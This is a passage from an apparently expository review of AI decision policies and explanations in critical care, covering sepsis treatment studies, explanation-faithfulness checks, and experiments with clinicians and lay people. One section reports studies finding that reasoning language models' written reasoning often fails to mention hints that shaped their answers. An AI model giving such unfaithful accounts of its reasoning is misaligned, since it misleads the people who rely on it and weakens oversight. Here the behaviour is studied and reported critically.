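Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually get norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In this study, called OVISS, the researchers trained a policy on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour, the policy recommends whether to start vasopressin, but not what dose to give.

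On the records of 10,217 patients from other hospitals, the policy would have given vasopressin to 87 percent, while doctors gave it to 31 percent. The policy would also have started the drug earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when doctors' actions matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

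There are reasons to doubt such a large benefit. Among patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 14 percent got it in the recommended hour. The result was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues grouped the data into two-hour steps, or when they gave the parts of the reward equal weight. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole effect if it raised both the chance of following the policy and the risk of death by somewhat more than 45 percent. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found much smaller benefits. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide that teaches clinicians to assess such studies, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and urges caution because OVISS found more benefit than one would expect. However, those trials tested the drugs in general, while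 OVISS is about timing. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

OVISS also compared its policy with three rules that fit in a sentence, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7. Following any of them was associated with a higher risk of death than doctors' usual practice. This may have been because the rules were late rather than because they were simple, since all three start vasopressin only once the patient is very sick or has been in shock for 12 hours. But a rule that started everyone on vasopressin two hours after shock began, which the study included as a check, also showed no benefit. The study didn't test a short decision tree optimised by computer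 on the same data, which is what Rudin would recommend.

Physicians can't read the OVISS policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues explain it with SHAP, a feature attribution method. The inputs SHAP ranked highest were the time since shock began, an organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and the blood lactate level. These make medical sense, but a physician who knows them still doesn't know at what dose or lactate level the policy would start vasopressin.

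*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial that would directly test a much simpler policy. It assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine-equivalent dose reaches either 0.1 or 0.4, though doctors can depart from the assigned threshold when they think a patient needs something else. If the lower threshold saves lives, doctors will have a policy they can remember, supported by a randomised comparison. The trial wouldn't show whether the OVISS policy's finer distinctions between patients add any benefit.

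### Checking an explanation against the model

Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model is hard because nobody has a list of the true reasons for the model's decisions to compare it with. Researchers use indirect checks instead.

If the explanation is a simpler model, researchers can count how often it chooses the same action as the original. This count can be misleading for the reason Bastani and colleagues gave, and also when the original always takes the same action, as the trained network did throughout the recorded games in one of the *ReShap* experiments. A decision tree that always chose that action, whatever the situation, would have matched the network perfectly without explaining anything.

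If the explanation scores the inputs, researchers can change the inputs it ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than when they change others. Choosing the replacement values is difficult. Qian and colleagues note that blanking out part of the input can create a state unlike any the policy has encountered, where its behaviour is little evidence of how it normally behaves. They instead average over states that the policy visits and that share the remaining inputs. This is more realistic, but an input can then get credit just because it usually occurs with one that matters.

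Developers can also test an explanation method on a model when they know what its decisions are based on. For example, they can train a model on images in which a small mark gives away the answer, then check whether the explanation identifies the mark. Failing this test casts serious doubt on the method, but a method that passes may still fail on a model that relies on subtler cues.

### Three explanations of the same call

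The small neural network for the hospital ward shows why different methods disagree about how much each reading contributed to a decision. For a patient with a blood pressure of 94, 26 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation of 95 percent, the network's output was to call the doctor, because the score for calling was 1.886 higher than the score for rechecking. A reading's contribution is the part of that lead that is due to it.

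One method changes each reading very slightly and measures how much the lead changes. Another replaces one reading at a time with its normal value (120, 16 or 96 here) and measures how much the lead falls. SHAP takes its name from a third method, the Shapley value from game theory. It starts with a patient whose readings are all normal, switches them to the real values one at a time, measures how much each switch adds to the lead, and averages the results for each reading over the six possible orders.

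| Reading | Effect of a small change | Fall in the lead if normal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.112 | 1.456 | 0.857 |
| Breathing | 0.084 | 1.632 | 1.267 |
| Oxygen | 0.014 | −0.070 | 0.301 |

(The small change is a tenth of a unit on the network's own scale, which is 2 points of blood pressure, 0.4 breaths or 0.2 points of saturation, and the column ignores the direction of the effect.)

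The first method ranks blood pressure highest, and the other two rank breathing highest. The last two columns also differ on whether the oxygen reading was a reason to call. With this patient's pressure and breathing, an oxygen reading of 95 gives a slightly lower score for calling than 96 would. But if the other readings are normal, going from 96 to 95 raises the score by 0.81, and the Shapley value includes this increase in its average.

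All three results are correct. Each is an exact calculation on the same network, but they measure different things. This may be why the Australian clinicians saw two conflicting lists of factors for the same alert. A nurse who sees only a list headed "most important factors" can't tell what it measures.

More importantly, all three columns would lead a nurse to conclude that the network called because of the patient's pressure and breathing. But if both had been normal and the oxygen still 95 percent, the network would have called anyway, with a lead of 0.27. The explanation may therefore pass a test based on scores, since the lead drops by most of its value, but fail one based on the decision, which stays the same. To discover this, the nurse would have to ask what the network does with other patients, which is a question about the whole policy.

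Heatmaps can fail in a simpler way, by hardly depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, erasing what the networks had learned. Some methods then produced very different heatmaps, as they should, but others produced nearly the same ones as before because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Such a heatmap would outline a scratch on a metal part whether or not the scratch was why the camera rejected it.

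This supports Rudin's claim that post-hoc explanations can be false, but since some methods passed the test, it doesn't show that they all are.

### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Language models can produce explanations that look much more like a colleague's. Many write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and a physician might take this as a record of how the model decided. Researchers can test this by giving the model a hint and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint when its answer relies on it.

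In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' accounts of their reasoning mention what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

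In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. They asked models, in separate conversations, whether one thing was bigger than another and whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models systematically answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This suggests that the models leaned towards "yes" before they produced the argument. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

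So the same model looked almost perfectly faithful in one study and mostly unfaithful in the other. The two tests detect different faults, because a model can be consistent about which of two things is bigger and still fail to mention a hint it relied on. Both studies used models since replaced by newer ones, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The studies also looked at single answers, not whole policies.

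A physician can check the facts that the written reasoning cites, such as a kidney test result, but can't assume that the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer. An earlier note in the file that suggested the same dose may be the reason for the answer even if the reasoning never mentions it.

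## Experiments across many tasks: following a policy and deciding better with explanations

Some experiments with human participants test whether people can follow a policy, meaning work out what it will do. Others test whether people make better decisions with its help. These two outcomes are easy to confuse.

A nurse can follow the ward tree perfectly, in the sense of predicting its answer, and still make a bad decision by acting on that answer. The tree's answer can be to wait an hour even when a patient is very sick and taking 40 breaths a minute.

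### Tracing a tree by hand

Silva and colleagues tested whether people could follow policies for cart-pole, the pole-balancing task. They gave 15 people an online questionnaire with three policies: a hardened decision tree, a hardened rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a small neural network. For each policy, participants predicted what it would do in five states of the cart, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. The researchers also timed them.

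Silva and colleagues had made the network easier than a real one by reducing its weights to two possible values and removing the activation functions, such as the step in the ward network that turns negative results into zero. Participants still rated the tree and the list significantly higher and finished significantly faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

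Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, even with 15 people. But the reported tests cover only ratings and time, not whether the predictions were right, and people can misread a tree quickly and still like it. The ratings also don't show which policy was best. The rule list averaged only 414 points out of 500, while the tree and the full network scored almost perfectly. Participants only had to trace the policies, so a worse policy had no consequences for them.

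Cart-pole is also a toy task, and the study didn't test professionals. Tracing a cart-pole policy doesn't require the kind of judgment a physician needs to decide whether a dosing policy's thresholds make medical sense.

Two more recent studies used a harder game, Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player collects pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree that imitated a trained network. Participants worked out what it would do in four states of the game and rated how much they trusted it, while the researchers recorded their accuracy and response times. Qian and colleagues used the same exercise with 50 people in their study of the ReShap method.

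The trees in both studies ask about 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. One of the ReShap exercises gives feature 2 as 6,187.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 12 as 6,892.5. With the tree that Qian and Zhao describe, a participant would solve it like this:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.3? Yes, so go left.
2. Is feature 4 at most 2,304.7? Yes, so go left.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,694.6? Yes, so the answer is action 7.

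A participant can do this without knowing where the ghosts are, which the tree doesn't show. They could get all four exercises right without knowing whether action 7 was a good move. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning and suggest that models trained on both images and language could supply features that do.

In the second study, the exercises also don't match the tree described. Qian and colleagues describe a new tree whose first question is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but none of their four exercises gives a value for feature 13. The exercises use the same features as the older tree, on the same scale, so the 50 participants may have traced the older tree instead.

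Both papers conclude that their methods preserve human comprehension and trust. But everyone in the tracing exercise used a tree, so the results can't show that the tree was easier to follow than a network or any other aid. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because people who don't know what the features mean have little basis for trusting or distrusting the tree.

In all three studies, people saw a whole policy but answered questions about one state at a time, which tests only the weaker of Lipton's two senses of simulatability. A test of the stronger sense would include questions like "Is there any patient with more than 30 breaths a minute for whom this tree would wait?" Someone who approves a policy for a hospital has to answer such questions, as does a lawmaker who votes on a tax schedule.

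### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both outcomes with the same models. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

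People who saw the formula with two facts were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes than people who had the black box. The researchers tentatively attribute this to information overload. Participants who were busy with the numbers in the formula may have paid less attention to what was odd about the apartment.

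This appears to be the experiment Ghassemi cited when arguing that transparency can backfire. It is a problem for Rudin's position in particular, because the formula was the model itself and not a post-hoc explanation. Still, the participants were not property experts and judged one apartment at a time. The doctors who would object to a model that treats asthma as protective know a lot about asthma and could study the model before any patient arrived.

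Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared tracing tests, which are easier to run, with tests of decisions in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. How well people predicted an AI's output from its explanations was a poor guide to which explanations helped them make real decisions. Their ratings of trust and preference didn't predict how well they decided either. So the ratings in the cart-pole study and the tracing scores in the Ms. Pac-Man studies can't replace evidence about decisions.

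### How to pool experiments

Many experiments have tested decisions directly, and their results conflict. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles into one estimate. Each study compared separate groups of people and measured the share of decisions each person got right.

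The first step is to put the results on a common scale, the standardized mean difference. In an invented experiment, 100 people with explained advice get 76 percent of cases right on average, and 100 people with unexplained advice get 74 percent. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standardized mean difference is (76 − 74) / 10 = 0.2. In a second invented experiment, with 25 people in each group and the same standard deviation, the averages are 80 and 74, which gives 0.6.

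A simple average of the two would be 0.4, but the second result is much more likely to be a fluke. A meta-analysis therefore divides each result by its variance, a measure of how much it would vary by chance if researchers repeated the experiment. Here the variances are about 0.02 and 0.08, so the large experiment gets four times the weight of the small one:

(4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.28

This calculation assumes that explanations have the same true effect in both experiments. That isn't realistic when one task is investing money and another is classifying medical images. Haag therefore used a random-effects model, which adds an extra variance for real differences between experiments. If the extra variance is 0.04, the totals become 0.06 and 0.12, and the large experiment counts only twice as much as the small one:

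(2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6) / 3 = 0.33

The result is an average of effects that differ from task to task, so it doesn't predict what will happen on any particular ward.

### What explanations add to advice

Haag made two main comparisons, one with about 4,600 participants and the other with about 7,700. For each result, the last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person with explained advice scores higher than a randomly chosen person in the other group, where 50 percent means no difference. This chance is Φ(d/√2) if scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, where d is the standardized difference between the groups and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

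| Comparison | Standardized mean difference | 95 percent interval | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |
| Explained AI against AI alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51.4% |

People who received AI predictions with explanations did clearly better than people with no help, but most of that benefit could come from the predictions. Comparing them with people who received only the predictions isolates the effect of the explanations, and the difference shrinks to 0.09 standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is less than one extra correct decision in every hundred.

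Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random. The 17 studies at low risk of bias gave an average effect of 0.05, the 12 with some concerns gave 0.11, and the four at high risk gave 0.28. Leaving out the four high-risk studies lowers the overall estimate to 0.07, which is no longer statistically significant.

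Even the "low risk" group of studies may overstate the benefit of explanations. Because preregistration is uncommon in much of this research, Haag included studies whose only fault was that they had not published a plan in advance. Without such a plan, it is harder to tell whether researchers picked the analysis that made explanations look best. However, a statistical test showed no sign that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. The interval of −0.04 to 0.14 is compatible with no benefit or a small one, but not with the large benefit that people seem to expect when they say that nobody can reconsider a decision without an explanation.

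No type of explanation was reliably better than the others. The averages were 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Only the first was significantly above zero, but the intervals for the other two were much wider, and chance could easily account for the differences between the three. Counterfactual explanations could still help someone like CK, who wanted to know why a company had turned her down and was not trying to classify anything. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it suits the task, in line with cognitive fit theory, but the analysis did not measure fit.

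Most of the experiments in the comparison with AI alone are fairly consistent with a small benefit from explanations, rather than with large benefits in some settings cancelling out harm in others. Five unusual results account for most of the variation. Without them, the average effect is 0.10, and the share of variation that chance can't explain falls from 50 to 15 percent. Explanations do cause harm in some cases, though. Haag describes an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how people weighed the available information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

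### The same accuracy with fewer mistakes caught

Accuracy can also hide a change that matters for the argument about catching mistakes, because it can stay the same while people catch fewer of them. Imagine an AI that is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 68 of its 80 right answers and reject 8 of its 20 wrong ones, so they get 76 cases right. With explanations, they find the AI more convincing, so they accept 72 right answers but reject only 4 wrong ones, and again get 76 right.

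| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |

A meta-analysis of accuracy would show no effect, even though underreliance has fallen, overreliance has risen, and people catch half as many of the AI's mistakes. That may be acceptable if a wrong "yes" means a needless blood test, but probably not if it means a dangerous dose. Experiments on explanations should therefore report underreliance and overreliance separately.

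Haag's analysis concerns explanations of single predictions, mostly produced by post-hoc methods. It excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output and studies that gave explanations only after a task, to help people with the next one. It also covers only classification, while a policy for sepsis must choose among doses and deal with their consequences hours later. The analysis is good evidence against assuming that a list of factors beside a recommendation will help a physician decide, but much weaker evidence about what people could learn from reading a whole policy.

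### Asking people to think first

One possible reason for the small benefit is that people don't examine explanations carefully. They may decide early that the AI is generally good, then accept its answers and treat the mere presence of an explanation as reassurance.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to prevent overreliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait while the AI appeared to work, or click a button to ask for help. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately.

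Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A hospital that chose its software based on staff preferences might therefore pick the version that helps staff catch the fewest mistakes. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. A forced delay that is harmless when someone is judging a picture of a meal could be dangerous in septic shock, although a physician could still write down a provisional dose before looking at the algorithm's.

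Another approach is to withhold the recommendation, so that people can't accept it automatically. Miller proposed in 2023 that programs should instead offer evidence for and against the options a person is considering. A nurse on the ward who was thinking of waiting an hour would see evidence for waiting, such as an acceptable oxygen reading, and evidence against it, such as fast breathing. The nurse could then look at the case for calling the doctor.

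Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Towards the New XAI*. People who received evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions, and relied less on the AI, than people who received either a recommendation with an explanation or only an explanation. However, they showed slightly more underreliance than people who received the recommendation. Underreliance would do more harm as the AI got better, because ignoring a very accurate adviser usually leads to worse decisions.

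Neither design needs an interpretable policy. A program could calculate evidence from an opaque model, as long as the evidence is faithful to the model. The experiments varied when people saw the AI's help and whether it included an answer, and those choices seem to matter at least as much as the type of explanation.

### Tips for running a kitchen

The decision experiments discussed so far all concern separate cases. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) tested readable advice on a task where each decision affects the next. This is a rare direct test of whether people decide better when given part of a learned policy in words.

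Bastani and colleagues wanted an algorithm to find rules for better decisions in records of what people do at work, and their motivation came partly from medicine. Experienced physicians have learned to order laboratory tests and scans as early as possible to avoid delays later. This rule is easy to state but hard to discover, because many other decisions also affect how long a patient waits. Physicians can learn it from better-performing colleagues, but a doctor in a rural hospital may not have any nearby.

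The researchers built a game in which a player manages a virtual kitchen with three workers, who differ in how quickly they chop, cook or serve. The player assigns them tasks to complete a set of burger orders as fast as possible. It can be better to leave a slow worker idle until a more suitable task comes up than to give the next task to whoever is free. As with a dose given for sepsis, the effect of a choice appears only later and depends on other choices.

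The algorithm first trains a neural network to play well. It also estimates the policy that human players follow, π_H, from records of their games. It then looks for a single tip, ρ, of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A player who adopts the tip uses it whenever the condition holds and otherwise plays as before, a combination written π_H ⊕ ρ. The best tip is the one that most improves the total reward J:

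ρ* = arg max J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

A simpler method would be to find the situation where people and the network disagree most often. But frequent disagreements may not matter, just as when a tree imitates a network. Suppose players disagree with the network 40 times a game about who should serve, at a cost of a tenth of a second each time, and five times about who should cook, at a cost of three seconds each time. A tip about serving would remove more disagreements but save only 4 seconds, while a tip about cooking would save 15. (These numbers are invented, and in the real game the costs depend on one another.)

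The algorithm can't calculate the best tip exactly, because a player who follows a tip gets into situations that the old records don't cover. Testing every possible tip on people would be far too expensive, so Bastani and colleagues used an approximation based on the old records.

They then ran randomised experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In the normal version, participants played the same kitchen three times. In the other version, the chef left after two rounds and participants played four more without one, which was especially difficult because they had to unlearn the strategy they had just worked out. In both versions, people who saw the algorithm's tip did substantially better than people who saw no tip or a tip chosen by a simpler method.

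As participants gained experience, they better understood why the tip mattered and improved in ways that went beyond it. They varied in how far they adopted the tips, and Bastani and colleagues write that their approach works as long as people can understand both the tip and the reason for it. This is some of the best support for the idea that people benefit from understanding a policy. A recommendation that applies only to the current order gives a player much less to learn from.

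The tip is much smaller than an interpretable policy, though. It picks out one important difference between what people already do and what they should do, which is close to the contrast that Miller says people look for. It doesn't describe everything the network would do or explain why the network made a particular choice. Players would already know most of a complete policy for the kitchen. The same may be true of physicians, who don't need a decision tree to learn that very low blood pressure is dangerous but might benefit from one line on when to start vasopressin.

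The comparison groups show that a well-chosen tip is better than no tip or a less well-chosen one, but not that it is better than following an opaque network's instructions at every step. If the network plays much better than people do, a player who followed it might finish faster than one who had learned a useful rule. The tip has the advantage when the network is unavailable or when the player has information that the network lacks.

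A tip can also go out of date. Bastani and colleagues computed separate tips for the kitchen with and without a chef, because the best way to divide the work changes when the chef leaves. A player who understands the reason for the old tip might notice that it no longer applies.

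## Experiments with physicians

Physicians know far more about patients than the people in most experiments know about apartment prices or burger kitchens. They may therefore be able to tell when an AI's reasons are bad, as the argument about catching mistakes requires. Researchers have tested this with skin diseases, medical scans and sepsis. Almost all of these experiments tested explanations of single outputs. Even when the advice came from a learned treatment policy, physicians saw its recommendations for one patient at a time and could not read the policy.

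### The same explanations for lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how explanations affect people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

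In the first experiment, 623 lay people looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Everyone judged 12 photographs with help from a neural network that classified 10 of them correctly. One group saw only the network's prediction and its confidence score. The other groups got a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they had the AI's help.

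| What lay people saw | Network right | Network wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language-model explanations helped most when the network was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They seem to have made people follow the network more in both cases. Whether that pays depends on how often the network is right. If its accuracy is a, the expected change in people's accuracy with a language-model explanation is

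13.4a − 21.1(1 − a)

With ten of the 12 predictions right, this gives the 7.7-point gain in the table. If the network were right only half the time and people reacted in the same way, they would lose about 3.9 points with the explanation and 3.0 with the prediction alone. People might trust a worse network less, so the real losses could be smaller. The explanation beats the plain prediction only if the network is right more than about 58 percent of the time. The average gain is therefore poor evidence that the explanations improved anyone's understanding. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Ghassemi, one of the study's authors, as saying that lay people did better because they relied on the models more, and that the team had simply managed to train very good ones.

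In one of the misleading cases, the network mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and the language model wrote that one half didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign, but a lay person had no way to judge whether the mole was asymmetric enough to matter.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions such as eczema and Lyme disease and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. The plain prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the language-model explanation by 17.7.

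Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. This holds on average, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the language model to 4.4 points better, so the experiment doesn't establish that the explanations made physicians less accurate. Wrong advice from the network hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. This is why some accounts of the study stress that physicians were resilient and others that language models helped them least.

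The physicians' resilience is less impressive than it seems, because their accuracy started at 11.5 percent and could not fall much further, whereas the lay people started at almost 70 percent. Physicians who would have missed a diagnosis anyway lose no accuracy by replacing their own wrong answer with the network's.

The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. They would have scored about 79 percent by copying the network's diagnosis every time, but with its help they scored about 33 percent. The share of their lists that included the right diagnosis rose by 43.5 points, so they often added the network's diagnosis without putting it first. That is useful if the next step is a test, but if the first diagnosis decides the treatment, they relied on the network far too little.

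A fairer test of expertise gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if their final answers were correct only on cases where the network was right, and found more deferential participants among the students. But someone who ignored the network and failed the hard cases would get the same label, so it partly measures skill. It is therefore less surprising that deferential participants had also done worse before they saw any advice.

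One clear advantage of language-model explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without any AI. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Half gave their own answer first, and the other half saw the AI's answer from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. The finding that physicians resisted wrong advice comes from the half who answered first.

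More physicians were deferential when they saw the AI first. The increase was largest with language-model explanations, at 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weakness in the protection that expertise gives. That may be right, but the groups were small. Xu and colleagues divided 153 physicians among eight groups, about 19 in each, so 19 points is three or four people. Final accuracy was about the same whether or not physicians saw the AI first.

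Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. However, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, reports an experiment in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice first. Both could be right, because deferring to an AI improves accuracy if the AI is much better than the clinician and reduces it if the AI is worse. A hospital therefore has to know how accurate its system is, and for which patients, before it can decide whether clinicians should see the advice first.

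### Explaining doses that have no right answer

Researchers can check a diagnosis made from a skin photograph against the correct one, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient with sepsis. So researchers who study treatment advice have often measured how much it changes doctors' decisions rather than whether it improves them.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how recommendations from the AI Clinician, the policy that sorts sepsis patients into 750 groups, affected doctors' prescriptions. The team, which included some of the AI Clinician's developers, showed 86 intensive care doctors the records of real patients and asked them to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. For some patients, the doctors saw only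 the record. For others, they also saw either what doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation.

The AI's advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation didn't make it more influential. Advice without an explanation moved fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients with no advice, and advice with an explanation moved them by 85. Vasopressor doses moved by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases.

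That isn't surprising given what the explanations contained. The AI Clinician recommends the same doses for everyone in a group, and each explanation listed the five readings on which the patient was closest to the group's average. The list helps explain why the policy put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should get those doses. If it includes a normal sodium level, for example, the doctor learns that the patient resembles others in the group but still has no reason to give more fluid. Some doctors said the listed variables made no physiological sense.

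The doctors rated the explanations about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and how useful they found them was unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. They rated evidence from randomised trials as more important to their use of such a system than evidence from past records.

The experiment can't rule out that the explanations improved decisions. They might have led doctors to follow good recommendations more and bad ones less without changing the average shift. To detect that, the researchers would have needed to know which recommendations were good.

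### Doctors who negotiate with the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) retrained the same kind of policy on newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients. The clinicians decided about the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a recommendation in words, and for the third, a recommendation with a chart of the readings that mattered most. For the fourth, they saw a chart that compared five treatments by the policy's estimate of their value and by how often doctors had chosen them.

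The charts made the AI seem more useful and raised the clinicians' confidence in it, but clinicians didn't agree with it more often. They made the same choice as the AI about 42 percent of the time in all three AI conditions, compared with 33 percent when they couldn't see its recommendation. With 24 decisions in each condition, the difference is two decisions. The ratings are also hard to interpret because everyone saw the versions in the same order, so clinicians may have come to like the AI more as they got used to it. The researchers deliberately chose patients for whom the policy disagreed with usual practice, which probably kept agreement low.

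The clinicians' comments were more informative than how often they agreed with the AI. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other 12 did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the vasopressor but reject the fluid, accept the treatment but change the dose, or agree with the advice but delay acting on it.

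In these negotiations, explanations sometimes made clinicians less willing to follow the AI. One clinician went against it because they couldn't see why low blood urea was a reason to give fluids rather than vasopressors. That might have been good judgement, or the policy might have found a real pattern that doctors don't know about. A chart of important readings doesn't help to determine which is true.

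The clinicians also found faults in the set of treatments the policy could choose from. One of its fluid doses was 75 millilitres over four hours, which a participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". The developers had divided past doses into five levels with roughly equal numbers of records in each, and patients had received little fluid in most four-hour periods, so the levels came out low. Anyone could see this problem in a list of the 25 possible treatments, which is a reason to show clinicians at least part of the policy, even if the rest stays opaque.

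Several clinicians also objected to committing to a risky treatment for four hours. One planned to start with fluids and add a vasopressor within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. That plan is a small policy, because it includes an action for each of two situations. The AI recommended a single action for the next four hours, and clinicians couldn't tell from the explanations what it would recommend if blood pressure stayed low. They could have looked this up in a readable policy, but the experiment didn't include one.

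### Making a better decision from bad advice

The largest of these sepsis experiments could measure the quality of decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked five experienced intensive care physicians to rate every treatment option for six difficult patients, and counted the top-rated options as optimal. Then 228 other physicians chose treatments for four to six of these patients. Each received AI advice for all but one of their patients.

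The AI worked differently from the AI Clinician:

1. A neural network finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient's current condition.
2. The system sorts these cases by which of 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors they received.
3. It calculates the death rate for each combination.
4. It recommends the combination with the lowest rate.

A physician can follow steps 2 to 4 without mathematics, but step 1 is opaque. Another weakness is that if 100 cases are spread over several treatments, some death rates depend on only a few patients, so chance may decide which treatment looks best.

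On the records of 6,928 patients, the system's policy looked better overall than what doctors had done. But the advantage disappeared for the patients doctors most want help with, those who had many abnormal readings or whose plausible treatments differed widely. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) also recommends concentrating AI support on decisions that vary a lot between doctors.

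The experiment compared three kinds of advice. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid.

| Advice | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

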